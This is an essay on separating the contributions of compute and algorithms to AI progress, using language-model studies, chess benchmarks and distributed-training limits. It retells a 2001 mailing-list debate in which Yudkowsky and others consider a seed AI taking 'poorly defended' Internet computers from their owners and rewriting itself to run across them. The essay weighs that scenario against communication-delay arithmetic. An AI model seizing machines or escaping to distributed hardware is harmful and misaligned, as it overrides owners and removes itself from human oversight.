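Sutton uses his own bitter lesson to criticize the models most people cite in support of it. According to The Decoder, he objects that they get their knowledge at design time instead of discovering it themselves. He also points to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier, though he considers it "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build the alternative. They argue that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations, which will always go out of date because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator.

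His proposed design, Oak, is fairly elaborate. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, every component learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. The agent forms abstractions in five stages. For example, it might construct a feature for whether a door is open, set itself the task of opening the door, learn how to do it, learn to predict the consequences, and use those predictions in its plans. Nobody tells the agent about doors, so the design is consistent with the bitter lesson. But people would still specify much more about how a mind should work than they do for a transformer.

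Sutskever worries that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a student who does well after 100 hours to have the better career. LeCun has made a similar point about driving, which teenagers learn in about ten hours.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gave the teenager a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. If people learn those efficiently too, he thinks they probably have a better general learning method than today's models. He says he has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them in public. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case part of the advantage would come from hardware.

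Human brains learn from far fewer examples than today's large models need, which is a good argument that a better learning method exists but a weaker argument that general AI needs it. A model that takes a thousand times as many examples as a person can still surpass the person if the examples exist, and in mathematics a computer can generate and check as many as developers can pay for. The inefficiency does more harm in work where feedback is slow or rare, such as running a company.

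Defenders of the current approach also have replies to Sutton. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate about how far text models can go is over and that they will reach general AI. A more substantial reply is that models do learn after training, from the information they are given, as GPT-3 did from examples in its prompt. A model could also keep notes on its work and reread them the next day. But such learning leaves the weights unchanged, and it's uncertain whether notes can replace years of experience. The host of Dwarkesh Podcast also suggested to Sutton that language models might be a foundation for agents that learn from experience, in which case continual learning would add to the current design instead of replacing it.

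I find Sutton's objection the stronger of the two for general AI as defined here, because much intellectual work involves learning things that nobody has written down. But he objects that a part is missing, and he expects that part to be a general learning rule. Neither he nor Sutskever wants to return to writing out the contents of a mind, as McCarthy and the young Yudkowsky did.

Investors are funding the search for new ideas. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years, although fewer than 35 percent of them had released a commercial product. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $8 billion. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed speculation that the company had a model whose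 weights change while it reads, but the report relied on rumours and anonymous testers.

Sutskever thinks his company can test such ideas without the largest computers. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and asked how a laboratory with fifty ideas would recognise the next transformer among them. Sutskever answered that his company has enough compute to convince itself and others that an idea works, partly because its larger rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers.

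## Separating the contribution of compute from that of algorithms

When a new model beats an old one, part of the gain comes from doing more arithmetic and part from using the arithmetic better. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference year. Suppose each year the hardware behind the largest training runs grows fourfold and new methods reach the same results with a third of the arithmetic. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3). After three years, a laboratory has 64 times the hardware and 27 times the efficiency. Someone using the original methods would need 1,728 times the original hardware to match its newest model.

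Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit between them. Log 4 is 56 percent of log 12, so in this example hardware gets 56 percent and algorithms get 44 percent. The example is close to Epoch's figures, mentioned earlier with Cotra's forecast, of 3.6-fold growth in training compute and roughly threefold growth in efficiency.

### How researchers measure efficiency

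Researchers measure efficiency by comparing how much compute methods from different years need to reach the same level of performance. If a 2022 method needs 10²⁴ FLOP and a 2024 method needs 10²³, efficiency has risen tenfold. Retraining old models is expensive, so most studies instead fit a formula to the published results of many models.

The best-known study of this kind is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023, then fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves with time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14), so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). They still attributed 60 to 95 percent of recent improvements to compute, because spending on hardware had grown even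 faster than efficiency.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced these gains. They started from an estimate, based on Ho's work, that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without particular improvements. The LessWrong comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists the six they tested, which include the AdamW optimiser, a learning-rate schedule and a way of encoding each word's position. Together, the tested improvements accounted for less than a factor of ten. They estimated from other papers that everything else added less than another factor of ten, which left more than 99 percent of the supposed gain unexplained.

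Gundlach's group found most of the efficiency gain by testing at several scales. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, and its advantage grew with compute. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an LSTM needs C¹·² units of compute to match a transformer that uses C units. The transformer is then 1.6 times as efficient at 10 units, 16 times at a million and 63 times at a billion. Once the group allowed for such effects, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

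This makes it hard to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms cleanly. In the example, a researcher with a billion units would credit the transformer with a factor of 63, but somebody with ten units would have gained very little from it. The hardware and the algorithm produced the gain together, and no accounting rule can divide it between them. This dependence on scale also means that algorithmic progress for small models has been much slower than the headline figures.

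The LessWrong commenter objects that Gundlach's group left out the most advanced published methods, such as those in DeepSeek's V3 model. One of these is a fine-grained mixture of experts, in which each layer has 256 small specialist blocks and sends each token to only eight of them, plus a shared block that every token uses. The objection is fair about progress since 2023, but it doesn't help explain the missing gains, because the period Gundlach's group studied ended before those models came out.

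Training data further complicates the split, because most estimates of "algorithmic" efficiency count cleaner text as a better algorithm, even though the training program is unchanged. A study summarised in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* compared how much better data and better models contributed to progress from 2019 to 2025. It used each year's openly published recipe, which collects the known improvements in architecture, optimiser and so on. At the fairly small scale tested, most of the progress came from data.

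### Two small cases that anyone can check

Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, originally cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week, according to a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces. In January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that scored slightly better on a standard set of tests for about $73, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

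We can split this factor of 600 using the published speeds of the chips:

- Renting a chip for an hour cost $8 in 2019 and about $3 in 2026, which gives a factor of 2.7.
- An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a TPU v3.
- The remaining factor is about 27, and it comes from better training methods, better data and code that keeps the chips busier.

A factor of 27 over seven years is only 1.6-fold a year, well below the threefold figure for the largest models. Gundlach's results would lead us to expect this slower rate for a small model.

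But small models can also improve quickly when people try hard. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a network with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. Many of Karpathy's savings came from this contest, so much of the seven-year gain apparently arrived near the end. Progress may have been slower earlier partly because few people were working on such small models. METR warns that training 124 million weights is probably very different from training 100 billion.

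The price of using AI has fallen faster than the price of training it. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But the cost of getting 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents. An Epoch study of March 2025 found that the rate varied from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These falls in price don't measure how much the algorithms improved, because they combine the effects of cheaper chips, smaller models, better training and changes in what companies charge. A small model can also be cheap to run because a company spent a great deal on training it.

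### OpenAI's record of falling loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which gave outsiders a much better look at a leading company's progress. Each loss measures how well the base model, before reinforcement learning and other later training, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37 percent. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40 percent. The model that began solving open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent.

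METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to the data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws instead predict that steady growth in effective compute will bring a gradual slowdown. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss follows a power law, so each multiplication of compute by a given factor removes a fixed fraction of the avoidable loss. In the fits to Chinchilla's data, a twelvefold increase removes about a third. If effective compute grew twelvefold each year, an avoidable loss of 0.30 would fall by about 0.10 in the first year and 0.07 in the second.

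How strange the acceleration is depends on the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know this floor. The table shows the yearly growth in effective compute that would produce each pace of improvement, starting from a loss of 0.90. The numbers are only rough because they rely on the Chinchilla fits, which come from a different kind of text.

| Assumed floor | Growth implied by the pace of 2022–2025 | Growth implied by the pace since February 2026 |
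|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold a year | 16- to 25-fold a year |
| 0.65 | 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year | 250- to 570-fold a year |

If the floor is near 0.5, the recent pace is only moderately above the usual twelvefold growth. The slow years before 2026 look odd whatever the floor is, because effective compute was supposed to be growing much faster than twofold a year. A good explanation of why OpenAI's models suddenly started improving so quickly also has to cover why their base models had improved so little before.

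### What could explain the break

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI put off training bigger base models and then caught up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. This was because companies had run short of chips and researchers had found that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve a model. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says the timeline fits this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and then, around March 2026, it finished a model that Brockman described as two years of research coming together. Gw thinks the company next used its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession, and calls this the null hypothesis.

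OpenAI's account is similar. A footnote attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. This account deserves a lot of weight because OpenAI has seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But it is still one company's judgment about itself, and Pachocki doesn't say how much compute went into each model, which one would need to know to separate the contribution of hardware from that of methods.

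The evidence from Anthropic allows for a larger contribution from automation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated the company from inside and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. Such estimates are hard to make. In a July study, METR noted that Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code it merged, but that nobody knows how to convert lines of code into research progress.

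The way progress was measured could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published numbers may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to guess, so a better model could get the same score as its predecessor. That would make the slow years look slower than they were. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an illusion.

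The sample consists of code, and a company that puts more code into its training data will get a lower loss on code even if the model gets no better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that the loss of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code is a poor guide to their general abilities. Extra code in the training data is unlikely to explain everything, though, since the later models also became far better at mathematics.

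Companies can be compared when they use the same test. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokeniser, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's loss. If Microsoft also published how much compute it used, we could learn something about how efficient the two companies' methods are.

### What the loss leaves out

Loss misses a large part of algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives the comparison he made with an index of capabilities:

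| Model | Base-model loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored lower than both reasoning models. While loss stayed nearly flat over those years, the length of the tasks that AI could complete also grew faster than before. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts at each piece of code and no outside tools.

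In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens outside pre-training. Among open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) with equally good base models, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests that about half of the recent progress in those models would have happened without any improvement in the base model. Ivanov acknowledges that the share may differ at the leading private companies.

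The reverse puzzle appeared in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a base model could improve a lot while its benchmark score improves less, because the score also depends on how well the model uses a long answer. METR published the hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

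Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them much less. That is under a thousand times the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, yet these models do things GPT-3 couldn't come close to doing. Neither compute nor algorithms alone explains the difference. A thousandfold increase in compute is enormous, but nobody in 2020 had a training method that would have used it to produce a model able to work as a software engineer.

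### Chess

The contributions of compute and algorithms are easier to separate in chess than in language, because the rules never change, anyone can run an old program on a new computer or a new program on an old one, and ratings put the results on one scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong author writing as hippke tested Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. Its rating was about 3,400 on a 2020 computer and still about 3,000 when he cut its computing power to that of a good home computer from 1997. The best programs that people ran on home computers in 1997 were rated about 2,500. Better software therefore added roughly 500 points on the old hardware, and better hardware added another 400. Hippke estimated that on an ordinary 486 computer from 1994, Stockfish would have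 matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

The opposite experiment keeps the old program and speeds up the machine. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon did this around 1982 with Belle, their chess machine at Bell Labs, by letting copies that looked different numbers of moves ahead play one another. Belle's rating rose from about 1,200 when it searched four half-moves ahead to about 2,300 at nine. But the gain from each extra half-move shrank from more than 300 points for the first to about 120 for the last, and each one takes five or six times as much calculation. Computers became a few hundred times faster between 1997 and 2020, enough for three or four more half-moves. At 120 points per half-move, that would have added at most 400 or 500 points to an old program's rating, and probably fewer, leaving it around 2,900, far behind Stockfish.

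These figures suggest that hardware and software contributed roughly equally to progress in chess on home computers, but they come from different programs and rating lists and could easily be off by a hundred points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses historical records instead of experiments and attributes between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in five fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting, to computing power.

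In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million in 1997. So twelve years of improvements in chess programming could make up for roughly a ten-thousandfold difference in speed, at least at the level of strong human players.

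### Whether the old computers were fast enough

If a 486 could have beaten Kasparov, perhaps an old computer could have run a mind. Two founders of AI research defended this idea, which is the opposite of the view that compute is enough. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them. Marvin Minsky's argument was about memory. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he cited experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in which people learned and kept only about two bits a second. At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would accumulate about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc.

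Minsky's arithmetic is right, but Landauer measured what people can recall or recognise in tests. Those tests don't measure whatever the brain needs to see, move, understand speech and form memories. Today's models also take up much more space. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, for example, need about a trillion bits at ordinary precision, several hundred times Minsky's estimate for a lifetime of memory. Today's models may use storage wastefully, but nobody has shown how to fit the same abilities on a compact disc.

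We can test the claim about speed by imagining that someone takes today's published methods back to 1995. The fastest computer of that year, the Numerical Wind Tunnel in Japan, ran at about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If the modern chips in the earlier examples work at 40 percent of their peak speed, training would have taken about this long:

| Model | Compute | Time on the fastest computer of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
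| Speedrun model, 124 million weights | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3 weeks |
| Model equal to GPT-2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6 to 7 years |
| A model of 10²⁵ FLOP, below Kaplan's ceiling | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 million years |

As the first row shows, a government laboratory in 1995 could have trained a network that writes mostly grammatical English, a quarter of a century early, if it had known how. The same run would have taken about 300 years on a home computer. There was also roughly enough text. The first large crawl for the AltaVista search engine collected about ten million web pages in August 1995, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million, though the pages of 1995 were probably shorter. But nobody could have assembled the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

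So McCarthy was right that people were using old computers far below their potential. But with known methods, 1995 hardware falls short of general AI by a factor of about a million, and 1970s hardware was roughly a thousand times slower still. Closing the million-fold gap with better algorithms would take longer than the nearly thirteen years implied by their usual threefold gain per year, because Gundlach's results show that much of that gain appears only on large computers. Someone confined to 1995 hardware would have to make progress at small scale, where it has mostly been slower.

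McCarthy could answer that a program unlike any neural network would have been efficient enough. Nobody can rule that out, but no one has found such a program in the decades since. By Moravec's estimate, it would have to be about 600 times as efficient as the human brain to run at human speed on the Numerical Wind Tunnel. Chess programs did become far more efficient than people expected, but they had an exact definition of success and decades of refinement, neither of which an author of a general mind would have had.

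Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran a Llama model with a billion weights on a Windows 98 computer with a Pentium II processor. It produced one token about every two minutes, so a short paragraph would have taken several hours. Meta had trained that model on up to nine trillion tokens, and this training would have taken the fastest computer of 1995 about 12,000 years. If we count the weights as part of the program, an old computer could run a program that nobody in 1995 had the computing power to find. The condition "if only we knew how to program them" therefore includes an unstated need for a large amount of compute.

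### Why finding better algorithms takes compute

Improving Stockfish's algorithms also took a lot of computing power. Its developers test each proposed change by having the new version play the old one, often for tens of thousands of games, because a typical improvement is worth only a few rating points and luck can easily hide it. Volunteers' computers have played billions of these games. The resulting program can run on a 486, but a few 486s could never have carried out the testing.

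Developers of language models face the same difficulty at greater cost. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to discover that earlier researchers had been making their networks too large. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spent about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500, on each 1 percent speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The model now trains in under two minutes, but at that rate the 33-fold speed-up reached by the time of the study would have cost nearly $900,000 in labour.

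METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve the same training program. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were new at the time, achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. Catching such mistakes requires repeating the training runs, which is extremely expensive when each run takes three months instead of two minutes.

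Small experiments can also mislead. An invention like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, may look barely worthwhile in a small test, and a trick that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one. Researchers therefore have to check promising ideas on fairly big models, which takes chips the company also needs for other work. The publication Transformer reports estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 of the leading chips at the start of 2025 and used 44 percent of its compute to serve customers. Josh You of Epoch calculated that one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of the chips for three months. He thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible", partly because it would have left so little compute for experiments.

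Growth in hardware raises both factors in effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, because it allows larger training runs and more of the experiments that make later runs more efficient. If the supply of chips had stopped growing in 2012, algorithms would probably have improved much more slowly than threefold a year, and researchers might never have learned how well transformers work on large computers.

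## Communication delay and the limits of adding machines

The totals given so far for brains, worms and chips count operations without regard to where they happen. But companies that train large models put their chips close together and spend heavily on the links between them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest data centres hold less than 2 percent of the world's AI chips. If scattered computers could work as one, far more computing power would be available for general AI than any one site can supply.

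### The argument of May 2001

Members of the Extropians list argued about this for a week in 2001. Spike Jones asked whether the world's computers would be too weak for a fast takeoff if somebody wrote a seed AI that year. On 25 May, Yudkowsky answered that the Internet already had enough computing power for intelligence beyond the human level. He mentioned that Leitl preferred to call it "poorly defended" computing power, since an AI would have to take it from its owners. Yudkowsky expected that an AI without enough computing power would have no significant effect on society, and he thought a slow takeoff was unlikely either way.

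Robert Bradbury checked the arithmetic two days later. He put a human brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the Internet at 10¹⁰ machines with 10⁹ operations a second each. At those figures, an AI would need one machine in a thousand to match one brain. Bradbury doubted that it could get that many, because most machines were behind firewalls. He also pointed out that one brain's worth of power would leave none to spare for making altered copies of the AI and discarding the failures. His count of machines was too high, since it exceeded the number of people alive. With half a billion computers, a closer figure for 2001, the AI would need one in fifty.

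In *AI over the Internet*, Rogers (2001) objected to adding up the computing power of separate machines. He argued that slow links make distributed computing unsuitable for a large share of algorithms, including essentially every plausible design for AI, and that most problems would run more slowly across the Internet than on one good machine. He thought it more realistic to expect an AI in somebody's basement, where it could grow as its owner added computers on a fast local network.

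Rogers was right that a count of operations leaves something out. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* suggests comparing brains and computers by how much they communicate as well, measured in traversed edges per second. The test for computers times a search that follows every connection in a large random network, which takes little arithmetic but constantly requires fetching data from elsewhere. Half a billion home computers could have exceeded Bradbury's figure for the brain and still performed terribly on this test.

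Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should develop an AI on the Internet at first, but he thought that a mature seed AI that had started on a tightly connected cluster could rewrite itself to run on the Internet. Rogers replied that this missed the point. Adding machines to a distributed system raises its performance to a peak and then lowers it, and slow links make the peak come sooner. He said anyone could show this with a pencil and well-understood mathematics, and asked how an AI would get around this limit "without invoking magic".

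Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could adapt to slow network links by sending out many independent packages of work and collecting the results a second, a minute or an hour later. This wouldn't increase the size of its largest fast thought, but it could also have large slow thoughts, or a huge number of small fast ones. A human brain spread over the Internet would only slow down, because it can't reorganise itself in this way.

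Finney noticed a circular dependency in this plan. The AI might need the Internet's computing power to become superhuman, but have to be superhuman already to redesign itself for the Internet. He suggested that an AI that was superhuman only at software design might avoid this problem. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that couldn't avoid it would have to wait for a large enough supercomputer, but he expected software to be the main constraint. He guessed that an AI good enough to take off using the Internet would be only a month or two of progress away from doing so on the fastest supercomputer. If so, the Internet's computing power mattered much less than his first message suggested.

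Meanwhile Rogers estimated that a task that took a basement cluster a day might take an Internet AI years. Goertzel had worked through many such cases for Webworld, a system meant to let his AI project use outside computers, though he and his colleagues built only a crude prototype. He sorted the tasks by the connection they need:

- Real-time conversation, perception and movement need a supercomputer or a tight cluster. So does some logical thinking, because each step depends on the one before.
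- Computers with fast, permanent connections can breed populations of small procedures and call a central server to test each one.
- Computers on modems can do work that rarely needs contact, such as searching log files for better settings.

Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the only thoughts that don't fit on the Internet are those in which one operation may immediately need another's result and nobody can predict which. Rogers answered on 2 June that any AI must have this strong interdependence, and that any work it could send to other machines would have almost no effect on its core. The argument then became a factual question about how much of a mind's work depends on the rest at every moment, and in 2001 there was no general AI in which to measure this.

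### How long a message takes

Yudkowsky had borrowed a measure of delay from Anders Sandberg. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, defined it as

S = length / (signal speed × time of one processing cycle)

For a brain 0.1 metres across, with signals travelling at 100 metres a second and a cycle of a thousandth of a second, S is 1. Sandberg's later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* simplifies the measure to L/t, the latency of a message divided by the time of one local processing step. Messages in the brain take from a few to 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. A signal crosses a microprocessor in about 0.3 nanoseconds and a step takes about one nanosecond, so the ratio is 0.3.

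The 1999 paper estimates the Internet's ratio of communication delay to processing cycle time at about 3, surprisingly close to the brain's. That figure is right only if a cycle lasts about a millisecond, as it does in the brain, but computers had cycles of about a nanosecond. Sandberg (2012), in *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, gives a delay of about 100 milliseconds for long-distance messages, which is 10⁸ times a nanosecond cycle. At that ratio, a person who took one second over each step of an argument would wait about three years for a message.

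Some of this delay is unavoidable because no signal travels faster than light. If every part of a machine has to receive a signal from every other part within a nanosecond, the machine's radius can't be more than 15 centimetres. A computer the size of the Earth could complete only about 25 such exchanges a second. Sandberg thinks larger systems are still possible if they consist of smaller parts that each stay synchronised internally and exchange messages with one another more slowly. He says the brain works somewhat like this, since quick low-level systems handle most perception and movement while slower ones intervene when needed. This supports Yudkowsky's case, but a brain with a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a mind could work with a ratio of 10⁸.

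### When extra machines make a job slower

Rogers based his case partly on Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. Suppose a job takes one machine one unit of time. A share s of it has to happen in sequence, and n machines can divide the remaining share p equally. The job then takes

T(n) = s + p/n

and the speedup is 1/T(n). If 1 percent of the work is sequential, 100 machines finish about 50 times as fast as one, and 10,000 machines 99 times as fast. No number of machines can reach a speedup of 100.

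Amdahl's law doesn't give Rogers his peak, because an extra machine never makes the job slower. For that, the machines must also spend time communicating, and this time must grow as their number does. The simplest version adds a cost c for each machine:

T(n) = s + p/n + cn

Extra machines reduce the second term and increase the third. The total is smallest when these two terms are equal, at n = √(p/c). The table shows the speedup when s is 0.01 and p is 0.99.

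| Machines | No communication cost | c = 10⁻⁶ | c = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 83 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 50 | 1 |

With the shorter communication delay, performance peaks at about 1,000 machines and a speedup of 83. With the longer delay, it peaks at about 100 machines and a speedup of 33, and 10,000 machines take slightly longer than one.

Rogers was right that pencil and paper are enough to show a peak, but the result depends on how the machines communicate. If they combine their results in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, the number of communication rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, n. If communication time is c × log₂ n, with c still at 10⁻⁴, the best number of machines rises from 100 to about 7,000 and the speedup from 33 to 88.

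Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed job. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get a larger computer usually give it a larger problem, and that the sequential share then often shrinks. Developers of neural networks likewise use larger clusters to train larger models on more data. To show that an AI can't use the Internet, Rogers would have needed realistic values of s and c for the best way of organising its work, and he had no way to find them.

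### Limits inside one data centre

Moving data is a problem even when all the chips are in the same building. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out how large a training run can become before chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To keep it busy, developers have to give it blocks of numbers about 900 rows by 900 columns. If they spread a network over too many chips, each chip's block becomes too small to keep it busy.

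Some of the work also has to happen in order. Each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before, and each update to the weights has to wait for the previous update. Developers can assign successive groups of layers to successive chips, like stations on an assembly line, but the last station has nothing to do until the first items reach it. If there are k stations and the developers cut each batch of text into m portions, the fraction of time that stations stand idle is

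(k − 1) / (k − 1 + m)

Eight stations are idle 88 percent of the time with a single portion, but only 11 percent of the time with 56 portions. Cleverer schedules can reduce idle time further, but they also need many portions.

Splitting a batch into more portions generally requires a larger batch, but enlarging the batch helps little beyond the critical batch size. Each update uses the average of the changes calculated from each example in the batch. Once that average is precise, more examples barely improve it, and the network still needs nearly as many updates. Extra chips therefore can't reduce the training time below the number of updates multiplied by the number of layers and the delay at each layer. This minimum time is the sequential share in Amdahl's law.

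Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that in a three-month run on 2024 hardware, chips would start losing a lot of time above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and delays would make the run impossible above about 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts both limits twice as high, a small difference for estimates this rough. The lower limit is only ten or twenty times the 10²⁷ FLOP used earlier as a round figure for the largest runs of late 2026. The best specialised links available in 2024 would raise that lower limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

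Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected that better links would allow training runs at most a hundred times larger. To go further, researchers would have to find ways to use larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers. Someone with a huge supply of chips could therefore find that adding more helped little without a better design. This is a real objection to the view that compute is enough, but it applies only to runs much larger than those that have already produced very capable models.

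### Latency and bandwidth between sites

The time a message takes is the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. Sandberg's 1999 paper quotes an old saying among network engineers that money can cure bandwidth problems but not latency problems, because nobody can change the speed of light. In training, bandwidth is usually the larger problem, so spending more can help.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with spare capacity. Together they would train a model with 72 trillion weights, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Each data centre would process part of every batch, and then they would combine their results. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds. Signals would need 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and sending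 the data would take nearly 200 milliseconds more. The exchange would therefore add less than 5 percent to the training time, even if all computing paused during it.

To send the data that fast, the company would need dedicated fibre with a capacity of six million gigabits a second, thirty times that of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. On a good business connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same exchange would take about 32 hours, so an extra tenth of a second of latency would make no noticeable difference.

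In this example the delay ratio is 0.005, because the local step is a 4.8-second batch instead of a processor cycle. The ratio of 10⁸ for the Internet is also correct, but it applies to work in which every operation has to wait for a distant one. The dispute between Rogers and Yudkowsky therefore depends on how much useful work a group of machines can do before it needs data from the others.

Companies have already trained models this way on a smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on roughly 3,000 chips split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at over 96 percent of the speed it reached in a single data centre.

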